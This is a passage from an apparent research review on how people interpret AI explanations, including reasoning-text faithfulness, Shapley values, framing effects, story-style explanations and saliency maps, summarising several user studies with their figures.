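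If either of two sentences is enough to produce the target, deleting them one at a time will make it seem that neither matters. The test can only find sentences that no other sentence can replace. Models tend to repeat the facts of a school problem in several places, while a remark such as "let me break this down" may occur once. Levy and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the mismatch between readers and models, since picking out one dependency is easier than finding them all. The sheep question shows that the test can also exaggerate the mismatch. Deleting sentences in pairs, or deleting every copy of a fact, would show by how much.

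The test also stops at the next sentence. If researchers delete the model's remark about going step by step, the model still has James's three numbers and may well reach 540 by a slightly different route. An applicant or an auditor usually wants to know what the answer depended on, and to find that out, researchers would have to delete a sentence, let the model run to the end and compare the answers.

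The choice of problems could also matter. All 15 came from a collection of school arithmetic, and both models solved every one. On problems this easy, a model may not need much of its own text. On a hard problem, where it has to carry intermediate results from one sentence to the next, the real dependencies might look more like the ones readers see. Levy and colleagues expect their main finding to hold in other domains, but they have tested only this one.

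Finally, participants had the unusual task of predicting, without practice or feedback, what a language model would write after someone had edited its text. A person could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still fail at this. The experiment gives good evidence that readers can't use the order and wording of a reasoning text to tell what caused each sentence. The figure of 29 per cent is specific to this test and these problems.

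### Inferences beyond the chart

Readers may not be to blame for misunderstanding an explanation that does not reliably record the model's computation. Xuan, Small and colleagues avoided this problem in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by explaining only simple, transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Anyone could check the explanations against these models, so the researchers knew the explanations were completely faithful.

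The models used up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each of 200 participants saw four types of explanation. The first was the model's structure, shown as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights. The second was a feature importance chart, which shows how much each measurement matters to the model overall. The third was a decision surface, a coloured plot of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed. The fourth was a counterfactual explanation.

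For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left out, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer". With the feature importance chart, for example, one statement of the second kind was that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows how much these measurements affect the prediction, but not whether they raise or lower it. Most people have heard that being overweight goes with diabetes, so it takes some care to notice that the chart doesn't show this.

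One statement accompanying the decision surface was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements for this person. But the researchers had picked the two plotted measurements at random from those with any importance. A reader who assumes that a chart shows what matters most would still agree with the statement.

For all four types, participants recognised what an explanation showed more easily than what it left out. They found the feature importance chart and the decision surface easiest to understand, but also read more into them than into the other two. People who misread an explanation were more confident than people who saw its limits. If a researcher had asked only whether the explanations were clear, the two most misleading ones might have scored highest.

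Confusion may also explain part of this result. Someone baffled by an equation may answer "cannot infer" because they can't infer anything from it, and the test counts this as seeing the limits of the explanation. That would make the difficult explanations look less misleading than they are, and would help explain why people who gave the right answer were less confident. Each type of explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been more tempting than others. A participant who agreed that a higher BMI raises the risk could also be right about the model, but was wrong to think that the chart showed it. That mistake would matter more for a model that had learned something unexpected.

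### Understanding that shrinks

Psychologists call a related kind of overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken a rough idea of the device for an explanation, and noticed only when they had to produce one.

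In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in readers of Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and coloured cells showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. They could also load other requests and try out invented ones. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features. Next, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. They rated their understanding again after each of these three steps.

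The researchers ran the study with 40 people under supervision and with 107 crowd workers on their own. The crowd workers also spent a few minutes with the predictions alone before they saw any explanation. The average ratings were as follows:

| Stage | Supervised (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | not part of this study | 4.33 |
| With Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
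| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers felt they understood the model fairly well after seeing only its predictions. Seeing the Shapley values raised their rating by 0.42, although some of this increase could have come from the extra time they had spent with the model. Judged by ratings alone, the explanation would have seemed successful, but on the eight questions the crowd workers averaged 2.66 correct answers and the supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

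The supervised group's ratings fell significantly once they had to write an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. The crowd workers' ratings hardly moved at that point and fell only after they saw that they had got most of the questions wrong. Chromik and colleagues count this as the illusion too, but anyone would think less of their own understanding after a bad test result. The crowd workers had also spent less than four minutes on the explanations, compared with almost ten in the supervised group. This suggests that writing an explanation can lower people's sense of understanding if they take the task seriously. The study can't show whether the Shapley values helped people predict the model's output, because everyone had seen them before taking the test.

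Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much. In a 2021 study cited by Jacovi and colleagues, Ehsan and colleagues compared computer-science students on an AI course with people with no AI background. Both groups inferred human-like mental abilities from AI systems' explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in natural language, but it persisted when the explanations gave no justification for the system's decisions. Both groups also placed unwarranted trust in numbers. A number such as −20 looks like a measurement, and few readers would guess that it depends on the baseline someone chose. Chromik and colleagues mention similar findings about professionals. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists and engineers taking charts from explanation software at face value and failing to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

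### Should the explanation tell the story itself?

Cedro and Martens (2026) argue in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* that if readers are going to construct a story anyway, it might be better to give them a good one. They use "narrative" for a kind of text, but this report uses it for what the reader constructs, so the text they recommend is called "story text" here. They object that most natural-language explanations are lists of features in order of importance. A list shows what influenced the prediction but not why, and readers have to piece the story together from separate facts. According to research in linguistics and the social sciences, people understand events better when a text connects them. Cedro and Martens therefore want explanations to have a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary.

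Cedro and Martens also propose seven automatic measures of these qualities. One of them shuffles the sentences and calculates the relative rise in perplexity, a number that is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. If perplexity rises from 20 to 25, the text scores (25 − 20) / 20 = 0.25. A connected story scores higher than a list of separate facts, because a list loses little when its sentences are reordered. They report that their measures distinguish stories from lists more reliably than standard measures of text quality, some of which give equally good scores to circular text that explains nothing.

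Shapley values, however, are a list of separate facts. Cedro and Martens illustrate their proposal with a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The model classifies her as a good credit risk. The loan amount pushes the prediction towards bad risk by 0.13. Her age pushes it towards good risk by 0.12, renting by 0.04, and the car and her sex by 0.03 each. In the story text, the model starts by looking at the amount, her age then acts as a counterweight, and her status as a renter builds on that shift to soften the initial concern.

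All the directions in this text are correct, but the writer has added the sequence. A Shapley value is an average over every order in which the features could come, so the numbers contain no first step and no later shift. A reader could easily conclude that renting helped because of an earlier step involving her age, which the numbers do not support. A measure that rewards texts for depending on sentence order will favour such additions whenever the underlying explanation has no order.

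The story also doesn't explain why being 22 and renting should make someone a better risk, which most readers would want to know and the attribution method did not determine. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a complete causal narrative, but they would require it to include how the model represents each feature and what the contrast case is. Someone has to discover these things before a writer can include them. Otherwise, fluent text hides the gap, and it may make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

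Explaining something as a story is easier to justify when the material has a causal order. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote two explanations of the same causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One described the variables and their relations directly, and the other placed the same relations in a story with a fictional character, a goal and a sequence of events. The researchers wrote both texts from a single list of facts, kept their lengths within 10 per cent of each other and checked each for unsupported claims. Without such controls, readers could do better with the story because it contained more information.

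In the main experiment, 240 people read either direct texts or stories about private tutoring and interest-rate policy, then answered six questions about what caused what. Readers of the stories got 91.5 per cent right and readers of the direct texts 87.9 per cent. The primary analysis found no reliable difference (p = 0.572). The estimated odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the stories, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, a range that includes both a serious loss and a very large gain. A secondary analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, found a significant advantage for the stories (p = 0.042). More than three quarters of the participants answered every question correctly, which left little room for either text to do better.

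Stories helped most clearly on questions about holding an intermediate variable constant. For example, tutoring affects sleep, and sleep affects test scores, so comparing pupils who sleep equally well leaves out part of tutoring's effect. Following events in order may make this easier to see. In the secondary analysis, the story's advantage on these questions was 9 percentage points, but that estimate is based on only two questions.

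The stories also made people feel more present in the situation, with an average of 5.77 out of 7 compared with 5.22, but did not make them trust the model more. If anything, trust was slightly lower.

Deng and colleagues then let 24 other people move freely between the graph, the direct text and the story. Many used the story for unfamiliar subjects and went back to the direct text or the graph to check a particular relation. Seven found that the characters and plot added irrelevant detail. One participant said a story had helped them understand why rice plants with a larger leaf area fall over more easily, but also complained that the stories included unnecessary information.

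These results are encouraging for story text, with two reservations. The stories explained a graph whose arrows already gave the causes and their direction, but an explanation of a credit score often has to be based on numbers that contain neither. Also, all six questions had answers in the graph, whereas Xuan and colleagues asked about relations that their charts left out. The experiment therefore can't show whether the stories led people to believe in causes that weren't there.

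## Does the wording of an explanation change the judgement?

The story and the direct text about private tutoring gave the same facts but differed in almost every other way. A much smaller change in wording could also affect how people judge an explanation. If applicants find "45 points earned" clearer or fairer than "55 points lost", they will rate two equally faithful explanations differently.

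### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

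Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving a number of lives has a value equal to the square root of that number, and losing them has the same value with a minus sign. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3, or 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

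Later work found that part of this framing effect comes from what each description leaves out. The phrase "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who will die, while the description of the gamble mentions both of its outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports experiments with 81 variants of the problem, built from 18 descriptions, on 906 people online and 521 students. Preferences depended a good deal on whether a description gave the positive or the negative side, but a considerable framing effect remained when the design balanced the descriptions. Heilman and Miclea also list several studies that failed to find the effect, and others that found a smaller one than in 1981.

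### When two wordings have the same content

A practical test for strict framing is whether someone given one version could write the other without new information. The disease problem passes, since anyone who knows that 600 lives are at stake can work out that 200 saved means 400 dead. Many experiments on machine explanations fail this test because they change the emphasis or tone, and may also add a claim.

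Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided framing effects into three types because studies of "framing" had been measuring different things. *Risky-choice framing* affects people's willingness to take a risk, as in the disease problem. It might affect a loan officer who can overrule the model and reads either that 80 in 100 similar borrowers repay or that 20 in 100 don't. *Attribute framing* affects how people evaluate a thing, such as a score described as 45 points earned or 55 lost. *Goal framing* affects how persuasive a message is, usually by describing what people gain if they act or lose if they don't.

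Goal framing comes up naturally in counterfactual explanations and easily changes their content. "If you cut your debt to 22,000 euros, the model will approve your application" is true of the loan in the earlier example. "If you don't cut your debt to 22,000 euros, the model will refuse you again" is a stronger claim, though it sounds like the same advice with a warning attached. It may be false, because a higher income might also get the application approved.

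### Plus or minus 20

Feature attributions allow strict framing, because the lender's software can explain either the approval score or a rejection score equal to 100 minus the approval score. In the Shapley formula, this replaces every v(S) with 100 − v(S). The 100s cancel in each difference, so only the sign changes:

$$[100-v(S\cup\{i\})]-[100-v(S)]=-[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$$

The approval score is 60 + 5 − 20 = 45, and the rejection score is 40 − 5 + 20 = 55. "Debt lowers approval by 20 points" and "debt raises rejection by 20 points" therefore describe the same attribution. The two bar charts are mirror images, so in the rejection chart the long bar for debt points to the right, where many people would expect good news.

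Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, tested this choice of framing with explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations. The positive framing described how each feature affected the outcome the user would want, such as getting the loan. Participants judged these explanations more understandable, even when the prediction was negative. This suggests that a refused applicant would find "debt lowers approval" easier to understand than "debt raises rejection", although the second matches the decision more directly.

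Hadash and colleagues also tested labels that give the direction of each contribution in words, such as "leads to +5% eligibility". With labels, the framing of the contributions no longer affected understandability. The researchers had expected labels to help by saving readers a mental step. With an unlabelled bar of −20, the reader has to work out what the score measures and whether less of it is bad. Tversky and Kahneman found something similar when they did the arithmetic for people. Of 150 people who made two choices about money side by side, 73 per cent picked a pair that was worse than another available pair. When the researchers added up the pairs for another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

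Wording still mattered with labels, because positive labels did better than negative ones. A developer has to choose between "eligibility" and "ineligibility", and the choice can affect the ratings.

Both frames had the same content, so this is the closest of these experiments to a test of strict framing in machine explanations. Participants judged how understandable the explanations were, which isn't the same as understanding them. People who find a chart clear may still misread it, as the lenders who overrated their understanding of Shapley values showed. But these judgements are what matter to someone who evaluates explanations by ratings, since a method could be rated higher merely because its software plots approval and a rival's plots rejection.

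A quiz could show whether the positive framing also prevents mistakes. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, gave one to 546 people in two experiments. Participants looked at explanations of predicted house prices and answered questions such as whether a feature had raised or lowered the price. They did as well with plain bar charts as with waterfall plots, which join the bars end to end from the average to the prediction. The quiz compared chart types, not frames, but the same questions would work for frames. The advice to frame everything positively is hard to apply to house prices, because a seller wants a high price and a buyer wants a low one.

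### Credible or false?

*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments on misinformation warnings, with 2,692 participants in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19 from 1 to 7. Half were false, and each false item had a label stating that an AI system disputed it. Some participants also saw an explanation with three bars, showing scores from 1 to 5 for the content, the source and other users' comments. The bars were blue and ran towards "more credible" in the positive version, and were red and ran towards "more false" in the negative version.

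The first experiment, with 710 people, had only the positive version. The second, with 1,014, compared both versions with the warning alone. Its average ratings were as follows:

| Shown with the false items | Accuracy of false items | Accuracy of true items | Trust in the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only (390 people) | 3.17 | 5.48 | 5.49 |
| Warning and credibility bars (309) | 3.22 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
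| Warning and falsity bars (315) | 2.89 | 5.33 | 5.18 |

People who saw the falsity bars believed the false items less than people who saw the credibility bars, by 0.33 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.014). The frame accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation between people. It is less clear that the falsity bars made anyone better at telling true items from false ones, because ratings of the true items also fell slightly, and the effect of the conditions did not differ significantly between true and false items (p = 0.316). The wording may simply have made people more suspicious generally.

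Seo and colleagues attribute the result to compatibility. Earlier research suggests that negative information weighs more when people are deciding whether to reject something, and a warning prompts them to reject a claim. Hadash and colleagues found the positive framing better even for refusals. The two results seem to conflict but could both be right, because Hadash and colleagues asked whether the explanation was easy to understand, while Seo and colleagues asked whether a news item was true. A developer who tested only one of these outcomes would not learn how framing affects the other.

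The two charts also differed in content. To be equivalent, each falsity score should have been 6 minus the credibility score, so credibility scores of 1, 2 and 4 would become falsity scores of 5, 4 and 2. The researchers acknowledge that they reused the same scores instead. A false item with falsity scores of 1, 2 and 4 averages 2.3 out of 5, which makes it look less false than its counterpart with credibility scores of 1, 2 and 4. Anyone who relied on the numbers should have believed the item more, yet people believed it less. They were probably responding to the word "false", the red colour or both. This suggests that readers can miss what a chart reports and still respond to its general tone, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the colour.

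The framing hardly changed ratings when the highest bar was for users' comments (3.13 in one version and 3.10 in the other). Those comments openly contradicted the news item, so readers had little need for the chart to interpret them.

In the third experiment, 968 people also read that the AI system was reliable for half of the items and unreliable for the other half. The overall difference in accuracy ratings between the conditions disappeared. This may be because people now rated the false items at only 2.15 on average, which left little room for lower ratings, or because the researchers had changed how they screened participants. A difference of a third of a point that appears in one experiment but not the next is modest evidence, and only 1,233 of the 2,692 participants saw a framed explanation in an experiment that used both frames.

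Trust followed a different pattern from belief. In all three experiments, people trusted the system most when it gave no explanation, and trust didn't differ significantly between the two frames. The comparison with no explanation is weaker because people in the explanation groups had to answer three extra comprehension questions, and the researchers removed anyone who failed the test. In the first experiment this left 297 people with explanations and 413 without, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The two framed groups took the same test and stayed about the same size.

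### Warning a nurse about the cost

*How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Cabitza, 2027) describes an experiment with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical scenarios. The AI system's explanations were neutral, emphasised benefits, or emphasised downsides such as the risks of not following the advice. The nurses' diagnoses were more accurate with either of the slanted versions than with the neutral one. Emphasising downsides increased their reliance on correct advice the most, but often also increased *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a system even when it is wrong.

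This is goal framing, and the neutral explanation probably differed from the gain and loss versions in content as well as wording. A neutral explanation that gives the reasons for a diagnosis doesn't mention what will happen to the patient if the nurse ignores it. A nurse who reads about that risk learns about it, or is at least reminded of it. Comparing the gain and loss versions is closer to a strict test of framing, provided that they describe the same consequences.

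Accuracy can also rise without better judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse and the system disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 16. If she follows it in half of these cases, regardless of who is right, she gets 10 correct, 8 by following good advice and 2 by rejecting bad advice. If a warning about costs makes her follow it in three quarters of them, she gets 13 correct (12 + 1). She is no better at recognising bad advice. If the system had been right in only four cases, the same warning would have reduced her score from 10 to 7. Cabitza therefore recommends such framing only where the AI is reliable. A sample of 52 nurses is also too small to measure these effects precisely.

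Framing can also affect trust and reliance differently. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) gave 592 people differing descriptions of an AI system for choosing electricity tariffs, rather than differing explanations of its output. A positive account of the system's ability to learn increased trust, while a positive account of its autonomy made people rely on it less. An evaluator who asks only about trust could therefore miss a change in how much people rely on the system.

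### The same reasons in another tone

Language models make it easy to rewrite an explanation in any tone. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested explanations in formal, authoritative, casual, humorous and romantic tones, with a different selection of tones for each of three tasks. People rated how much they wanted to watch a film, how far they agreed with one side of a controversial question, or how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They first did the task without explanations, then with neutral explanations, and finally with explanations in one assigned tone.

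Tone influenced people's answers to the controversial questions whatever their age, gender or personality. For films and reoffending, however, older people were more susceptible to tone, and very extroverted people showed a gap between how they perceived the explanations and what they decided.

The clearest result comes from tasks in which people read arguments for one side of a controversial question, such as reasons to give children homework, or an advertisement for a film. These texts are not machine explanations in the sense used here. Only the reoffending task paired a model's prediction with reasons for it, and the effect in that task varied between readers. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the study examined age, gender and five personality traits across several tones.

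Changing the tone of an explanation can also change its content. Okoso and colleagues define the authoritative tone as confident, assertive and commanding. A loan officer who reads "the debt clearly rules this applicant out" could reasonably infer that the model was more certain than if the text had read "the debt lowered the score". If the model was equally certain both times, the authoritative text implies something false. In the experiment, participants always read the neutral explanations first, so any change in their responses afterwards could also reflect practice or boredom. Comparing the assigned tones with each other is therefore more informative. The experiment measured people's decisions and confidence, so it is relevant to persuasion but doesn't show whether anyone understood the model better.

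### Keeping the wording out of the result

Together, these experiments make it likely that wording affects ratings of machine explanations, but they don't establish the effect's general size. The 0.33-point difference in the misinformation experiment would be about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, enough to reverse a close result. The difference was in belief about the news, so ratings of the explanation itself might change by more or less.

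The simplest precaution is to counterbalance the frames, so that every method appears equally often in each. Suppose readers would rate a chart 3.7 and a prose explanation 3.6, and a positive frame adds 0.3. If only the prose has the positive frame, it scores 3.9 and beats the chart. If half the readers see each method in each frame, the chart averages 3.85 and the prose 3.75, which preserves the chart's lead of 0.1. The evaluator can also use the same data to measure how much the frame added. If it added more to one method than to the other, the evaluator should report the results for each frame separately, because the average would hide the difference.

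Another option is to show each reader both frames at different times. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) tested 102 people on all three types of framing in two sessions a week apart, and compared each person's answers between sessions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, although some may remember their first answers.

An explanation can also show both signs at once, for example "debt lowered your approval score by 20 points, which raised your rejection score by the same 20". The work on mismatched descriptions gives some reason to expect this to help, because giving both sides changed the usual pattern of choices. None of the experiments described here tested it on feature attributions. Some readers might count the 20 points twice, which a short quiz would reveal. Labelling the direction of each contribution takes less space, and Hadash and colleagues found direct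 evidence for it. An evaluator comparing several methods should use the same label for all of them.

The test readers should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, found that framing had a large effect on the choices of less numerate people, beyond what their opinions of the separate options could explain. Highly numerate people's choices followed their opinions of the options almost completely. Framing may therefore change how loan applicants judge a chart even if it doesn't change how data scientists judge it.

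Framing also affects language models' judgements, so replacing human readers with a model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) rewrote 1,000 real texts in a positive or negative light and compared how people and eleven language models judged their sentiment. All eleven models responded much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. The texts weren't explanations, but a developer who uses a model to grade explanations should still counterbalance the frames, as with human readers.

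## Does an explanation narrow what the reader considers?

A lender has to decide what to include in an explanation as well as how to word it. A loan officer who sees the sentence about the debt highlighted in dark red on the saliency map may give the debt too much weight or stop considering the unhighlighted text. Psychologists have studied both mistakes.

### California and the mental model

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their own lives, but both groups expected life to be better in California, Midwesterners by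 0.57 points and Californians by 0.64.

The students were right that Californians were happier with their climate, by 2.35 points, but this made no difference to how Californians rated their lives as a whole. When people compare two regions, they think of the climate at once, whereas people who live in a region mostly think about other things. Schkade and Kahneman call this focusing effect a *focusing illusion*.

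Mentioning a subject isn't always enough to produce the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about climate, and this didn't change how important they thought climate was. They also describe an earlier experiment in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. A highlighted sentence is probably more like the dating question, because the reader sees it just before making a judgement.

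Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird (1993) studied a more complete kind of neglect. A *mental model* is the internal picture of a situation that a person uses to reason about it. According to Butera and Buchs, in *Reasoning Together*, the 1993 work showed that people build very few mental models and seem to think only about what these models make explicit. This happened in deduction, decisions and thoughts about how events could have gone differently. For example, a loan officer choosing between approval and refusal may never think of offering a smaller loan. But people can overcome the effect, and later researchers suggested that a relevant alternative may come to mind even when nobody has mentioned it.

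### What the white part of the page can hide

Highlighting makes both mistakes more likely because the reader can't see what it leaves out. A white sentence may have had no influence on the score, or too little to produce a visible colour. The software may also show only the largest contributions.

Suppose the lender's model used twenty features, and debt contributed −20 to the score, income +5 and each of the other eighteen −1. A chart of the two largest contributions would leave out a combined −18. An officer who saw only that chart would have no reason to suspect that the small features together had lowered the score almost as much as debt had.

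A faithful map also leaves white anything the model didn't use. If the application mentions that the applicant is about to inherit a house, and the model doesn't use that sentence, it should stay white. But the officer has to decide about the applicant, and the inheritance may be the best reason to overrule the model. Readers in the earlier experiments on narratives filled gaps in an explanation with their own content, but readers of a map may not notice the gap.

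### The same colour, rated differently

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can read the importance of a word from its colour. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded red at varying intensities. They rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

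The researchers had assigned the colours at random, and differently for each participant, rather than taking them from any such model. Long words were therefore no redder on average than short ones, so if people rated long words as more important, the colour couldn't be the reason.

To separate the influences on the 7,500 ratings, Schuff and colleagues used an *ordinal generalised additive mixed model*. This assumes that readers have a continuous sense of how important a word is and divide it into seven steps when they give a rating. In simplified form, the perceived importance I for reader r and word w in sentence s is

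$$I_{rws}=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+u_r+v_s$$

Each f is a curve whose shape the software estimates from the data. The term u allows for readers who rate everything high, and v for sentences that get high ratings. The full version also includes interactions between pairs of factors. If readers relied on colour alone, the first curve would rise and the others would be flat.

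The colour curve was by far the steepest. It spanned roughly ten units of the underlying scale, while each of the other curves spanned about one unit or less, so people mostly read the map correctly. But five other factors also had significant effects:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A long word has a larger coloured area, which may make it seem more important.
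- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were redder, even if its own colour was the same. Readers seem to have judged colours relative to each other.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings. Readers were apparently mixing in their own view of what matters in a review.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

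One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One of them guessed that the model hadn't taken a person's surname into account.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran it in English with colours from a real attribution method. Word length had an effect in all three studies. The other effects were less consistent, and strongly positive or negative words had an effect only in the first study.

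### Bars and adjusted colours

The third study also tested two remedies, with 60 participants who each saw 50 sentences in every format. One remedy replaced the colours with a small bar for each word. All the bars had the same width and the same fixed top and bottom, so a long word no longer got a larger mark. This removed almost all of the influence of word length, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused the effect.

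The other remedy kept the colours but adjusted them. The software used the first study's results to predict which words people would misjudge, then made those they would overrate paler and those they would underrate redder. With adjusted colours, ratings no longer rose over the session. But word length still distorted the ratings about as much as before, though in a different way.

Neither remedy dealt with most of the other effects. Bars didn't stop people from judging words relative to each other, although the researchers had expected them to. Adjusting the colours also means the map no longer shows the scores that the attribution method produced, so a correction designed for crowd workers would mislead a data scientist who reads colours accurately.

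In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied how the words on either side of a word affect how important it seems. They recruited 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, and analysed responses from 64 people to random colours and from 36 to SHAP values. With random colours, a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important.

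The details of this pattern are uncertain. When the colours were random, the word on the left produced the effect within a phrase (p = 0.038), but when the colours showed SHAP values, the word on the right did. The study also reproduced the effect of word length with both kinds of colour. The researchers present their study as proof that such effects exist in one setting.

These studies show that readers can misjudge the importance of the words an explanation highlights. Participants answered questions only about the model, so the studies can't show whether the highlighting made anyone neglect other information when making a decision.

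### Counting the same trait twice

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 people act as investors. Each investor saw ten traits of a borrower and chose whether to lend 10 units of money. An investor who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

The investors first made ten decisions alone. They then made twenty with an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay, and finally judged the first ten borrowers again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw feature attributions from LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around a single case with a simple weighted sum.

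According to the attributions, competitiveness counted heavily against repayment, patience counted in favour of it and agreeableness hardly mattered. In response, investors more than tripled the weight they gave to competitiveness, nearly doubled the weight of patience and cut the weight of agreeableness by 45 per cent. Once the attributions were gone, investors kept some of the extra weight on competitiveness and patience, but agreeableness, which they had relied on most at the start, returned to its old weight. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people keep the lessons that fit what they already believe.

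The attributions also made the decisions worse. The table shows the percentage of decisions that earned the investor the most money:

| Stage | Predictions only | Predictions and attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| With help | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| After the help ended | 62.7 | 56.5 |

During the middle stage, the damage was concentrated among the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that these borrowers would repay, investors with attributions refused them anyway in 46.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for investors without attributions. For other borrowers, the two groups overruled positive predictions about equally often (23 and 19.4 per cent), so it is unlikely that the attributions had simply made people less willing to follow the system.

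The likely mistake is double counting, because the system had already used competitiveness to make its prediction. Suppose a loan applicant scores 52, above the approval threshold of 50, after the model has taken off 20 points for debt. An officer who refuses the loan because of the long debt bar in the explanation is counting the debt a second time.

Bauer and colleagues also studied 153 property professionals, who estimated the prices of German flats. The flats differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the local share of Green voters. Before and after the main task, the professionals stated how much they thought each feature added to or subtracted from the price per square metre. Those who had seen SHAP values changed their figures by 299 euros on average, compared with about 165 euros for those who had seen only predictions or had no help.

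The professionals' figures moved towards the SHAP values, and moved more when an explanation agreed with their earlier belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. This asymmetry is a bias, but moving towards the SHAP values can be reasonable, since the model had learned from almost 5,000 flats. The experiment can't show whether the professionals neglected other features, because the flats didn't differ in them.

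### When the order hardly matters

Readers may also focus on an explanation because they saw it first. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw an AI system make correct decisions early on relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw its errors first underestimated it.

This could be a problem for *explanatory interactive learning*, in which people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

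In the first experiment, the classifier was right on 60 per cent of 40 images in every group. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40, and for a third it stayed constant. In all three groups, the boxes participants placed had an average overlap of 75 or 76 per cent with the true position. Trust in the classifier was also almost identical across the groups.

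The order in which people saw the classifier's errors had its clearest effect on difficult images where the classifier's box was wrong. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, their own boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the classifier between two sessions. Its accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the second.

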